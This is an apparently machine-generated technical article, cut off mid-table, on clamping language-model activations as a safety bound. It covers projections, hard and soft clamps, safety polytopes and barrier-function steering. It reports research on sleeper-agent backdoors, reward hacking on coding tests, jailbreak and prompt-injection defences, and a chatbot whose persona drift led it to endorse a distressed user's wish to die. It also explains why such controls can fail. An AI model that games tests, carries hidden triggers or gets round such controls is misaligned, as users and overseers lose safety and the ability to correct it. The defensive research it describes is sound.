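# Clamping internal activations as a behavioural safety bound in neural networks

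## Hidden states, directions and interventions on them

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, ran a long conversation between the chatbot Llama 3.3 70B and a simulated user in emotional distress. The chatbot gradually stopped acting as a helpful assistant and began acting as a devoted companion, eventually endorsing the user's wish to leave the world behind. When the researchers replayed the same user messages while keeping one quantity inside the network above a set minimum, the chatbot kept its usual character and treated the messages as signs of serious distress.

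A clamp keeps a chosen quantity inside a neural network within set limits while the network runs. The hope is that the network will behave acceptably if its internal state stays within a familiar range. To judge whether it will, we need to know what the internal state consists of and how the network computes it.

### The hidden state and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the hidden state or, in many papers, the "activation". *Gemma 2* (2024), Google DeepMind's report on its open model, describes a largest version with 46 layers and hidden states of 4,608 numbers, so that version computes about 212,000 of these numbers per token.

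Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two parts. The attention part lets a token draw on earlier tokens. The feed-forward part, or MLP, transforms each token's state on its own. Neither part replaces the state. Each computes a vector and adds it to what is already there, and the running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the state after layer ℓ as

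h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ,

where h_0 is the embedding, the vector with which the token enters the network. The sum matters to anyone who wants to interfere. A change to the stream at layer 20 stays in the total that layer 21 and all later layers receive, unless one of them adds something that cancels it.

Before a layer reads the stream, the network rescales it. The most common method in recent language models is RMSNorm, for which *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) gives the formula

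norm(x) = γ ⊙ (x / |x|) · √d.

Normalisation divides the state vector by its length, multiplies it by the square root of d, its number of coordinates, and then scales each coordinate by a learned factor γ. The layer receives only this rescaled copy, which carries information about the state's direction but not its length. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) gives update equations in which the layer's output is added to the original, unscaled state.

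The length of the stream vector tends to grow with depth. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains that each layer takes the stream as its input, so its output tends to point partly in the same direction and lengthens the stream when added to it. In its comparisons, the streams of standard models were up to 120 times as long as those in a redesigned architecture. Later layers add to a larger total, which *SiameseNorm* (2026) describes as diluting their relative contribution. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that in Llama 3.1 70B, the layers' contributions relative to the stream drop sharply near the middle of the network and recover only in the last few layers.

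A limit in fixed units thus has different effects at different depths. A component of 10 is a tenth of the length of a state of length 100 and a hundredth of a state of length 1,000, and after rescaling the next layer receives it in that proportion. Rescaling also spreads the effect of a limit to coordinates that were not limited. For example, a toy state with coordinates (3, 4) has length 5, so its proportions are 0.6 and 0.8. Cutting the first coordinate to 1 reduces the length to about 4.1 and changes the proportions to 0.24 and 0.97. The next layer therefore receives a larger second coordinate, although only the first was limited. With thousands of coordinates this effect is usually tiny, but it can be larger if the limited direction accounted for much of the state's length.

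### What the network carries from one token to the next

A language model writes one token at a time. It computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the software uses these scores to pick one. The network then runs again on the lengthened text. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) divides this work into a prefill phase, which processes the prompt, and a decode phase, which generates one token per step.

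In every attention layer, the network derives two shorter vectors from each token's hidden state, a key and a value. *InfoFlow KV* (2026) defines both as linear projections of that state. A later token compares its own query with all the earlier keys, then averages the earlier values, giving most weight to those whose keys match best. The keys and values of past tokens don't change, so the software keeps them in memory (the KV cache) instead of recomputing the whole conversation at each step. Each new token adds one entry per layer. For a model with the dimensions of Llama 3.1 70B, Li and colleagues put the cache at roughly 320 KiB per token, or about 40 GiB for a prompt of 128,000 tokens.

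A hidden state can affect later tokens in two ways, through the cached keys and values and through the word the model produces. A clamp at one layer changes the keys and values that the layers above it store for that token, and every later token can use them. If the clamp is switched on halfway through a conversation, the older entries stay unchanged unless the software recomputes them. Lu and colleagues avoided this complication in their replays by applying the limit at all token positions.

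### Directions and projections

Single coordinates of the residual stream rarely mean much. Barez and colleagues explain that no operation on the stream singles out its individual axes, so one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get the same computation. A concept may therefore lie along any direction. Inside an MLP, however, a nonlinear function does single out the axes, because it acts on each coordinate, or "neuron", separately. Even there, many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts.

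Researchers usually find a direction by collecting two sets of texts that differ in some property, running the network on both, averaging the hidden states at a chosen layer over each set, and subtracting one average from the other. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of harmful and harmless requests, which yield a direction connected with refusal. Lu and colleagues computed their axis by taking the average state over responses in which the model behaved as its normal self and subtracting the average over responses in which it fully played another role, drawn from a list of 275.

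Dividing the difference by its own length gives a unit vector v. The projection ⟨h, v⟩ of a state h onto v is a single number, the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. It measures how far h extends along v and equals the length of h times the cosine of the angle between h and v. A high projection means the state resembles those from the first set of texts in this one respect. Zero has no special meaning on this scale, since both sets may well have positive projections, which would make a projection of zero abnormal for either.

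The method captures every average difference between the two sets, so if the harmful requests in the sample also happen to be shorter, v will partly reflect length. It also assumes that the network represents the property as a direction. Barez and colleagues regard this assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list work on concepts that networks represent in curved or otherwise nonlinear ways. Lu and colleagues think the assumption is likely flawed for their own axis.

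A difference of means also gives a direction only for a concept that researchers chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder finds many directions without needing that choice. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the hidden states of the first. It converts each state into a long list of strengths, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the state by adding up fixed directions in proportion to those strengths. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt state and the sum of the strengths, and the second penalty keeps most strengths at zero. Each direction is called a feature, and people or automated tools name it based on the texts where its strength is highest.

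The lists of features are long because, according to a widely held hypothesis, networks store many more concepts than they have coordinates by giving the concepts nearly perpendicular directions. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the typical list length as 16 to 128 times that of the hidden state. For the largest Gemma 2 model, that would be roughly 74,000 to 590,000 features. The rebuilt state never matches the original exactly, and features do not always match their names. A general feature sometimes stays at zero because a more specific one has absorbed its direction, and a limit on the general feature would miss those cases.

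### Reading, adding, deleting and limiting

Researchers can use a direction to read the hidden state or to change it. To read it, they use a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from the hidden state without changing the network. Barez and colleagues describe a probe that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) tested on a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a trigger in the prompt, such as a particular year, sets off a hidden harmful policy. The probe's direction was the difference between the mean hidden states for "yes" and "no" answers to a question like whether the model was doing something dangerous. Neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour appeared in those examples, but projections onto this direction still ranked a triggered input above an untriggered one more than 99% of the time.

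That result is about detection, though. Barez and colleagues stress that a probe can find information in a hidden state even if no later layer uses it. This is a serious problem for clamps, because limiting a quantity that accompanies bad behaviour without helping to cause it will not stop the behaviour, however tight the limit.

To test whether a direction has a causal role, researchers change the hidden state. Steering adds a multiple of the direction, so that h becomes h + αv, with α setting the strength. Lu and colleagues told Qwen 3 32B to act as a debugger and asked its name. Without steering, the model answered that it was Qwen, a language model. When steered away from its default character, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. This is decent evidence that the direction influences which character the model adopts, but weaker evidence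 about the mechanism, because the added vector may shift several features at once and a direction that works on one kind of text may fail on another.

Ablating a direction v replaces the hidden state h with h − ⟨h, v⟩v, which sets the projection onto v to zero and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. Researchers also use "ablation" for setting the output of a whole component, such as an attention head, to zero or to its average. Zhang and colleagues distinguish this from patching, where the replacement value comes from a run on a different input. If behaviour changes after an ablation, the ablated part contributed to it, but a lack of change is inconclusive because the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

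A clamp limits. The following table compares the four operations on three tokens whose projections are 2, 5 and 9.

| Operation | Effect on the projection | Result for 2, 5 and 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | none | 2, 5, 9 |
| Steering with α = −3 | shifts every value by the same amount | −1, 2, 6 |
| Ablation | sets every value to zero | 0, 0, 0 |
| Clamp with a ceiling of 6 | changes only values above 6 | 2, 5, 6 |

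Steering and the clamp bring the last token to the same value, but steering also lowers the other two, which were already normal, and ablation removes every difference between the tokens. The main practical argument for clamps is that they leave normal values unchanged. Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the work on the Assistant Axis, gives this as the reason for trying activation capping, a clamp that sets a minimum despite its name. It said that constant steering could reduce harmful answers but risked damaging the model's abilities, whereas a limit would act only when the state left its normal range.

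### Bounds with a numerical purpose

Engineers bounded activations in neural networks long before anyone proposed doing so to control a chatbot's character. The tanh function maps any input to a value between −1 and 1. ReLU6, common in vision networks for phones, returns 0 for negative inputs, leaves values between 0 and 6 unchanged, and returns 6 for anything larger. This limited range suits hardware that computes with low-precision numbers.

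Some language models cap their logits in a similar way. The method in *Gemma 2* divides each logit by a fixed cap, applies tanh and multiplies by the cap again. The cap is 50 for attention logits and 30 for the final logits over the vocabulary. With a cap of 50, a logit of 10 becomes 9.9 and a logit of 100 becomes 48.2. Models are capped this way for numerical reasons. *Methods of improving LLM training stability* (2024) treats capping as one option for keeping training stable at high learning rates, and the *PCMind-2.1-Kaiyuan-2B Technical Report* (2025) uses it to keep logits within the range of a 16-bit number format.

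None of this restricts what a model can output. The cap on the final scores preserves their order, so the most likely token stays the most likely. The cap also hardly limits the model's confidence, because with scores between −30 and 30, one token can still be about 10²⁶ times as probable as another.

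## Hard clamps, soft clamps and fixed values

A clamp on the hidden state can limit each coordinate separately, the projection along one direction, or the length of the whole vector. A hard clamp leaves values within its limits unchanged and moves values outside them to the nearest limit. A soft clamp compresses values more and more as they approach the limit. Researchers also use "clamping" to mean setting a quantity to a fixed value, which has different side effects.

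### Hard clamps

The simplest hard clamp is coordinate-wise clipping. With a lower limit a and an upper limit b, each coordinate x becomes

x′ = min(max(x, a), b).

ReLU6 is the case a = 0, b = 6.

A floor acts on a projection instead. Lu and colleagues write activation capping as

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where v is a unit vector and τ the threshold. If the projection is already at or above τ, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If it is below τ, the minimum is a negative number, the shortfall, and subtracting that multiple of v moves the state along v until its projection equals τ.

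If h = (3, 4), v = (0.6, 0.8) and τ = 7, the projection of h onto v is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. This is 2 below τ, so the clamp adds 2v = (1.2, 1.6) and the state becomes (4.2, 5.6). This h lies along v, but the clamp also works on states that don't, such as (5, 0). The projection of that state is 3, so the clamp adds 4v = (2.4, 3.2) and produces (7.4, 3.2), which also has a projection of 7. The part of the state perpendicular to v keeps its length of 4 and its direction.

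The formula is correct only if v has length 1. If v were twice as long and the threshold were doubled to match, the formula would change the activation by four times the required amount.

Replacing min with max turns the floor into a ceiling. Researchers have used "cap" for both. Lu and colleagues' "cap" is a minimum, because their axis points towards the character they want to keep. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, studied models that cheat on coding tests instead of solving the task. The main direction they use points towards the cheating, so their "cap" is a maximum, and they call a minimum a "floor".

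*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) checks whether a floor would bind by projecting the average state for a language onto the axis and subtracting τ. The floor would raise the average state if the difference is negative and leave it unchanged if the difference is positive. Individual tokens vary around the average, so a floor can bind on some of them even when the difference is positive.

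An interval clamp sets both a floor and a ceiling. If p is the projection and p′ is p clipped to the interval, then h becomes h + (p′ − p)v. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) add a steering vector and then clamp the projection to the range from 0 to 40 to keep the added push from producing degenerate text. The floor of 0 raises negative projections to 0 and leaves positive ones below the ceiling unchanged. It therefore cannot suppress the state's existing activation of the feature, although the paper describes it as doing so.

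A limit R on the length of the vector shrinks the whole state when it is too long:

h ← h · min(1, R/|h|).

The table applies these clamps to two states of length 5, with v = (0.6, 0.8) as before.

| Clamp | (3, 4) becomes | (5, 0) becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Each coordinate between −4 and 4 | (3, 4) | (4, 0) |
| Projection on v at least 7 | (4.2, 5.6) | (7.4, 3.2) |
| Projection on v between 0 and 4 | (2.4, 3.2) | (5, 0) |
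| Length at most 4 | (2.4, 3.2) | (4, 0) |

In a transformer, a length limit on the residual stream does little to the state's content at that point, but it gives later layers more influence over it. The next layer receives only a rescaled copy of the state, so shortening the state from 200 to 100 leaves that layer's output the same. If the output has length 10, it is now a tenth as long as the state instead of a twentieth.

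A ball around zero may also be a poor fit for states that spread widely in some directions and very little in others. An ellipsoid can set a different limit in each direction. *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026) defines the permitted set as the points u with (u − c)ᵀM(u − c) ≤ 1, where c is the centre and the matrix M sets the shape. The length limit is the special case with c = 0 and equal limits in all directions. Every point outside the ellipsoid has a single nearest point in it, but finding that point generally takes an iterative calculation, whereas a ball needs only one rescaling.

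*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) limits the angle instead, by setting a minimum at each layer for the cosine between the hidden state and a direction linked to coherent English. This limit stays equally strict as the hidden state's length grows, whereas a fixed minimum projection becomes weaker. A projection of 7 requires a cosine of 0.7 when the state has length 10, but only 0.07 when it has length 100. The cosine is also closer to the input the next layer uses.

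### Why the floor is the smallest change

Suppose the projection p is below τ, and let g be any state that meets the floor. The change d = g − h must have a projection of at least τ − p onto v. No vector is shorter than its projection onto a unit vector, so d has a length of at least τ − p. The clamp's change, (τ − p)v, has exactly that length, and a change in any other direction must be longer to meet the floor. In the worked example, the clamp moves (3, 4) by a distance of 2. Meeting the floor by raising only the second coordinate would mean raising it to 6.5, a distance of 2.5.

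Control engineers use the same calculation to correct unsafe commands to a machine. *PoSafeNet* (2026) projects a proposed command onto a half-space, the region on the permitted side of a flat boundary. Commands already inside stay as they are, and the rest move perpendicularly to the boundary. *Latent Barrier Steering* (2026) derives the formula with a Lagrange multiplier, the standard tool for minimising one quantity while respecting a limit on another. Its steps are short:

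1. Minimise the squared distance from the reference command, subject to one linear inequality.
2. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the correction must be λ times the gradient of the constraint, with λ at least 0.
3. If the reference command already satisfies the inequality, λ is 0.
4. Otherwise λ is the shortfall divided by the squared length of the gradient.

For a unit vector, the squared length is 1, so this reduces to the earlier floor formula. Once the limit τ is chosen, the state determines the strength of the correction, whereas steering requires choosing a single strength α that suits every token.

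"Smallest" here means smallest in ordinary distance, which treats every direction alike, although hidden states vary more in some directions than in others. Meek and colleagues therefore measure an intervention relative to the natural spread of the states, so that a step in a direction where states hardly vary counts as large. Suppose the first coordinate naturally varies twice as much as the second, and independently of it. By that measure, the smallest change that brings (3, 4) to a projection of 7 ends at about (5.3, 4.8), and the ordinary floor's (4.2, 5.6) is a larger disturbance. If size is instead the sum of the absolute changes in the coordinates, the smallest change ends at (3, 6.5). All three states meet the floor equally well. The standard formula picks the nearest in ordinary distance, which may not be the one most like the states the network normally produces.

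### What a hard clamp guarantees and what it loses

All the hard clamps above that move a state to the nearest permitted point share three properties when the permitted region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. (Half-spaces, intervals, boxes, balls and ellipsoids are all convex.) They leave states inside the limits unchanged. Applying them a second time has no effect, because the first application has already put the state inside the limits. They also never move two states further apart. A floor, for example, leaves the perpendicular parts of the two states unchanged, and the gap between their projections stays the same or shrinks.

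These properties hold only at the point where the clamp acts. Later layers can still amplify a small difference between two states or push the projection back below the floor. A second clamp at a later layer may therefore have an effect, even though a second clamp at the same place would not. Lu and colleagues had to clamp several layers at once to get a useful effect.

Clamping to a floor loses information because every projection below the floor τ becomes τ. With a floor of 7, two states with projections of −20 and 6.9 and the same perpendicular part become identical. Later layers cannot recover the difference from the clamped state, even if the network used it, but they may still find traces of it elsewhere, for example in the keys and values of earlier layers.

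The gradient along v also disappears below the floor. Training uses the gradient to determine how the output would respond to a small change in the state. Inside the limits, a small rise in the projection passes through in full, but below the floor it has no effect. The derivative there is 0, so training gets no signal along v, though it still gets one in the perpendicular directions.

### The tanh clamp

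A soft clamp avoids this sudden cutoff. The usual choice is tanh, defined as

tanh(z) = (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ)/(eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ).

It nearly equals z when z is close to 0 and flattens out towards 1 or −1 when z is far from 0. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, use it in a defence against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers. They replace a coordinate x with

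x′ = α · tanh(β(x − μ)) + μ,

where μ is the mean value of the coordinates in that layer. The result always stays within α of μ. They chose a smooth function because they worried that rigid limits would disrupt the model, and they wanted it to restrain outliers while leaving other values unaffected.

A soft clamp leaves ordinary values nearly unchanged only when its slope at the centre, αβ, is near 1. A value at a small distance d from the mean ends up about αβ · d from it, so the clamp halves ordinary deviations if αβ is 0.5 and doubles them if αβ is 2. The table gives the distance from the mean after clamping.

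| α | β | αβ | 0.2 becomes | 1 becomes | 3 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.38 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 1.81 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

Widening the range of values that the clamp leaves nearly unchanged requires raising α and lowering β in proportion. Gao and colleagues state that a larger β widens this range, but under the formula that is not generally true. With α fixed at 1, raising β from 0.5 to 1 helps because it brings the slope up to 1. Raising it further pushes ordinary values away from the mean, and at β = 10 the clamp sends almost everything to one of two values. If α changes along with β so that the slope stays at 1, a larger β narrows the range, as the last two rows show.

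The paper's automatic search started from α = 1 and β = 0.5. At these values, the clamp at least halves every deviation it acts on, including ordinary ones, because tanh(z) is never larger than z for positive z. The search also tuned the share of coordinates to clamp, starting from one half, so the clamp may skip some ordinary coordinates. The tuned defence blocked most of the jailbreaks in the paper's tests, but it could have done so while also altering ordinary values.

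Even with a slope of exactly 1, the range left nearly unchanged is fairly small. A deviation from the mean shrinks by 1% when it is about 0.17α and by 10% when it is about 0.58α. Keeping deviations of up to 10 accurate to within 1% would require a limit of about 58, which leaves a lot of room for abnormal values. One could instead leave values unchanged up to a threshold and apply tanh only to the excess, which preserves normal values exactly and avoids a sudden change in slope. With a threshold of 6 and an absolute limit of 8, for example, 5 stays at 5, 7 becomes 6.92 and 9 becomes 7.81.

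Soft clamps preserve the order of values, and mathematically their gradient never reaches zero. In practice, they soon behave almost like hard clamps as the deviation grows. When β(x − μ) is 5, the slope is about 0.02% of its central value, and in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, tanh already rounds to exactly 1 from about 3.5 upwards. Repeating a hard clamp has no further effect, but each application of a soft clamp shrinks the deviation again. With α and β both 1, a deviation of 1 becomes 0.76 after one application and 0.64 after two, so using a soft clamp at many layers can compress the state much more than any single layer's setting would suggest.

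### Fixing a value instead of limiting it

Unlike a clamp, steering and ablation also change states that were already normal. The literature on sparse autoencoders also uses the word "clamping" for a different operation. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines clamping a feature to c as setting its strength to c, whatever it was before, and leaving all other features unchanged. The feature's direction then appears at that strength on every token, including tokens where the feature had been absent. In the paper's tests, clamping a refusal feature lowered accuracy even in unrelated subjects such as maths.

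Some researchers fix the value only under a condition. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, set a feature to a negative number whenever it is active and otherwise leave it at 0. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) raises the threshold slightly so that the clamp triggers less often. In another variant from that paper, a set of features triggers a change to a different feature, one connected with refusal. For a feature with strengths of 0, 1, 5 and 12 on four tokens, the results are as follows.

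| Operation | Resulting strengths |
|---|---|
| Ceiling of 6 | 0, 1, 5, 6 |
| Set to 6 | 6, 6, 6, 6 |
| Set to −20 when active | 0, −20, −20, −20 |
| Set to −20 when above 2 | 0, 1, −20, −20 |

The conditional versions leave some tokens unchanged, as a clamp does, but they are discontinuous, whereas a clamp is continuous. Under the third rule, a strength of 0 stays at 0 but a strength of 0.01 becomes −20, so two nearly identical states can end up far apart. A clamp moves an excessive value to the edge of the permitted range, whereas −20 is a value the autoencoder would never produce, because its strengths are never negative.

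Farrell and colleagues needed negative values to get an effect. They tested a feature for evolution and natural selection on a biology question that the model answered correctly. With the feature set to 0, the model still gave the right answer with a probability above 0.99. It settled on a wrong answer only when the feature was set to around −18 to −20. Feature strengths can't normally go below 0, so setting this one to 0 is the same as imposing a ceiling of 0, the tightest clamp possible. In this example, that clamp had no noticeable effect, and changing the answer took a value outside the feature's normal range.

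A true clamp on an autoencoder feature can still disturb ordinary states if the software passes on the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, which slightly changes the state at every token even when the clamp does not bind. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* describes an optional remedy of adding the reconstruction error back afterwards.

A clamp leaves ordinary activations unchanged only if its threshold lies outside their range. A ceiling below the typical projection changes the activations on most tokens, and for those tokens it works much like setting the projection to a fixed value.

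### Conflicts between clamps

Designers may want to limit an activation's values along several directions at once. If the directions are coordinate axes, clipping one coordinate doesn't change the others, because the axes are perpendicular. Directions taken from data usually overlap, so clamping along one can change the values along the others.

Suppose v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (−0.6, 0.8), the projection onto each has a floor of 1, and the state starts at h = (0, 0). The floor on v₁ moves the state to (1, 0). Its projection onto v₂ is now −0.6, so the floor on v₂ adds 1.6 × v₂ = (−0.96, 1.28), and the state becomes (0.04, 1.28). This satisfies the v₂ floor but lowers the projection onto v₁ from 1 to 0.04. If the order is reversed, the v₁ floor holds and the projection onto v₂ drops to 0.04. The last clamp applied holds exactly, so the order in which the software applies them sets a priority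 that may be unintended.

The size of the interference depends on the angle between the two directions. Here their cosine is −0.6, so each unit the second clamp adds along v₂ reduces the projection onto v₁ by 0.6. Two floors on perpendicular directions do not interfere. If the cosine is positive, raising one projection also raises the other, which helps to meet two floors but would make a floor and a ceiling conflict.

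Steering guards can conflict in the same way. Eshraghi and colleagues rescale each steered state to its original length and also clamp its projection. Suppose a rescaled state has length 100 and a projection of 60. If the clamp then cuts the projection to 40, the length drops to about 89, so the state no longer has its original length.

One remedy is to repeat the clamps. In the example, the shortfall on v₁ is 0.96 after the first round, 0.35 after the second and 0.12 after the third. Each round multiplies it by 0.36, the square of the cosine. The state approaches (1, 2), where both floors hold. The smallest change that satisfies both floors leads to this same point and has a length of about 2.24, compared with 1 for either floor alone. The closer the two directions are to opposite, the further the state has to move. With a cosine of −0.99, the joint change would be about 14 long, and with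 exactly opposite directions no state could satisfy both floors.

The general method enforces all the limits at once by finding the nearest state g to h with ⟨g, vᵢ⟩ ≥ τᵢ for every i. *FISAR* (2020), a method for safe reinforcement learning, notes that such a problem normally needs an iterative solver unless there is only one inequality. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, apply the idea to language models. They use examples labelled safe or unsafe to learn a polytope, a region whose flat faces each represent one constraint. Before the model produces each token, their algorithm leaves the state unchanged if it lies inside the polytope and otherwise looks for a nearby state that satisfies every constraint.

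Chen and colleagues solve this only approximately, with a few steps of a method that penalises violations. They also define the polytope on features that a small additional network computes from the hidden state. The corresponding region of hidden states may therefore not be convex, and the guarantee that two states never move further apart may fail. Stopping early can also leave a state outside the limits. The exact solution for a state that starts outside them lies on the boundary, and *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* points out that an approximation can be arbitrarily close to that solution and still be on the wrong side. That paper's method therefore requires every block of its calculation to return a point inside the permitted region, even if a nearer one exists.

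## Does keeping the state in a safe region keep behaviour safe?

The case for using a clamp as a safety measure rests on three premises about some permitted region R of hidden states.

1. In the runs that researchers have observed, the unsafe behaviour occurs only when the hidden state is outside R.
2. The clamp keeps the state inside R at every token and layer it covers.
3. Premise 1 remains true while the clamp is running.

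If all three premises hold, the behaviour does not occur. Researchers can check premise 1 by collecting data, and a hard clamp satisfies premise 2 by construction at the point where it acts. Premise 3 is much harder to establish, because the data behind premise 1 come from a network without a clamp.

### Why the link can break

Suppose a toy state has two coordinates, c and r, and the unsafe behaviour occurs whenever c is above 5. In ordinary runs r always equals c, so the behaviour occurs only when r is above 5, and "r at most 5" looks like a safe region. With r clamped to 5, c can still rise to 9, and the behaviour still occurs. Premise 1 was true of every observed run, but the clamp has produced the state (c, r) = (9, 5), which no observed run contained.

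Something similar can happen in language models. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), Kocielnik, Song and colleagues applied the same steering to four open models while the models either answered questionnaires about risk or performed risk-taking tasks. The models' descriptions of their own risk-taking and their actual choices moved along largely separate directions. Clamping the self-description could therefore leave a model that describes itself as cautious but takes as many risks as before.

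Testing whether a direction has a causal effect can screen out such correlates. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) does this for a steering defence that stops AI agents from obeying instructions planted in the documents they read. A direction qualifies only if subtracting it reduces obedience to planted instructions and adding it increases obedience, without damaging the agent's ordinary work. On Llama 3.1 8B, adding the direction raised obedience from 13.5% to 55.8%. Most candidates failed the test, including two that cleanly separated attacks from harmless text but had no steering effect.

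A direction that affects a behaviour may be only one of many that do. *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* describes a search that starts from one steering vector and looks for others with a similar effect, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Limiting the activation along one of these directions leaves its projections onto the others unchanged. The search added the vectors from outside, so it shows that later layers would respond to them, but not that the network uses hundreds of such directions by itself. Later components may also restore an effect that a clamp has removed.

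### Regions learned from examples

The simplest region is a half-space, which is what a single floor or ceiling on a projection defines. Harmful text comes in many kinds, though, and one flat boundary may not separate all of them from harmless text. The polytope of Chen and colleagues, called SaP for "Safety Polytope", combines several half-spaces. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) writes the region as

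S = {z : φ_k · z ≤ ξ_k for every k from 1 to K}, with z = g(h).

Here g is the small additional network that computes features from the hidden state h, φ_k is the direction of the k-th face, and ξ_k is its threshold.

Chen and colleagues train g, the directions and the thresholds together. The training loss penalises a safe example for every inequality it doesn't satisfy by a set margin. For an unsafe example, the algorithm picks one face and penalises the example unless it violates that face's inequality by the same margin. The examples are labelled only "safe" or "unsafe", but some faces specialised, one responding most to kidnapping and another to bullying.

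In their tests with nine attack methods, the share of successful attacks fell from 55.8% to 3.3% on Ministral 8B, from 12.9% to 0.3% on Llama 2 7B, and from 27.6% to 11.8% on Qwen2 1.5B. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, hardly changed. However, many attacks on Ministral produced incoherent text. This probably counts as a failed attack, so part of that model's improvement may come from incoherent replies rather than refusals.

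In the same paper, Chen and colleagues trained an ordinary neural classifier of the same size on the same labels and used it in the same steering procedure. It distinguished safe from unsafe states more accurately than the polytope on all three models (97.3% against 91.2% on Llama 2, for example), but defended them less well. Accuracy measures how well premise 1 holds, so if premise 3 followed from premise 1, the more accurate classifier should have defended the models better. Chen and colleagues credit the polytope's geometry for the difference. Another possible reason is that a small, well-chosen change to the state can change a classifier's output without changing what the network writes.

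### Forward invariance and control barrier functions

A region can also have a curved boundary. A function b(h) usually describes the region, with positive values inside, zero on the boundary and negative values outside. Requiring the projection of h onto v to be at least τ is the special case b(h) = ⟨h, v⟩ − τ.

Control engineers use control barrier functions to keep moving machines within limits. They call a region forward invariant if every trajectory that starts inside it stays inside it. A function b is a control barrier function for a region if some control input can always keep the region forward invariant.

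1. Describe the motion as ḣ = f(h) + g(h)u, where ḣ is the state's rate of change, f is the drift (the motion without any control), u is the control input and g describes how the input acts on the state.
2. By the chain rule, b then changes at the rate ḃ = ∇b(h) · (f(h) + g(h)u).
3. Choose u so that ḃ ≥ −αb, where α is a positive constant.
4. On the boundary b is 0, so the condition forbids b to fall and the state cannot cross. Inside, b may fall, but after time t it is still at least e^(−αt) times its starting value, which never reaches zero.
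5. Outside, b is negative and the condition forces it to rise. The violation shrinks at least as fast as e^(−αt).

Suppose b is a car's distance from a wall and the driver can set the speed directly. With α at 0.5 per second, the car may approach at up to 5 metres per second from 10 metres away, but only up to 1 metre per second from 2 metres away. A hard clamp on the car's position would let it drive at full speed until it touched the wall, then stop it instantly. No real car can stop instantly, so engineers want a rule that slows it earlier.

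The condition in step 3 is linear in u, so finding the permitted input closest to the intended one means minimising a squared distance subject to linear inequalities. This is a quadratic programme, which engineers can solve quickly while the machine is running.

### BarrierSteer

In *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) apply this method to language models and call it BarrierSteer. They treat the hidden state at layer 20 as the moving state and each new token as one step of time. Since nobody knows the safe region in advance, they learn it as four barrier functions, each a five-layer network that turns a hidden state into a single number.

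The training data are the model's own answers, which an automated classifier labels safe or unsafe. Every token inherits the label of its answer, so the harmless opening words of a harmful answer count as unsafe. This yields about 2.75 million labelled states per model. Training minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

L_safe = Σ max(0, −b_k(h)), summed over safe states h and all barriers k

L_unsafe = Σ max(0, min_k b_k(h) + ε), summed over unsafe states h

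The first loss is zero when every barrier is at least 0 on every safe state. The second is zero when every unsafe state has at least one barrier at or below −ε, where ε is a safety margin.

The default version then merges the barriers into one smooth function,

B(h) = −(1/κ) ln Σ e^(−κ b_k(h)).

B is never larger than the smallest b_k, so a state with B ≥ 0 satisfies all the barriers. B is nearly equal to the smallest b_k when κ is large and much lower when κ is small.

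To choose the correction, Tran and colleagues assume that the state can be moved freely. They set the drift f to zero and g to the identity, which leaves ḣ = u. The intended input is u₀ = h_t − h_{t−1}, the change from the previous token's state to the current one. When the current state violates a barrier, the method solves

minimise |u − u₀|² subject to ∇B(h_t) · u + αB(h_t) ≥ 0

and replaces the state with h_{t−1} + u. With only one constraint, the solution has a closed form:

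u = u₀ + λ∇B(h_t), where λ = max(0, −∇B(h_t) · u₀ − αB(h_t)) / |∇B(h_t)|².

The correction uses the floor formula with a different shortfall. Because it needs no iteration, it took 2.4 milliseconds per token on Qwen2 1.5B, compared with 191 milliseconds for SaP with 100 optimisation steps.

A single flat barrier with a floor of 7 shows how the rule differs from a clamp. The table uses α = 0.01, the strength used in the paper's main tests.

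| Previous projection | Current projection | After a hard floor | After the barrier rule |
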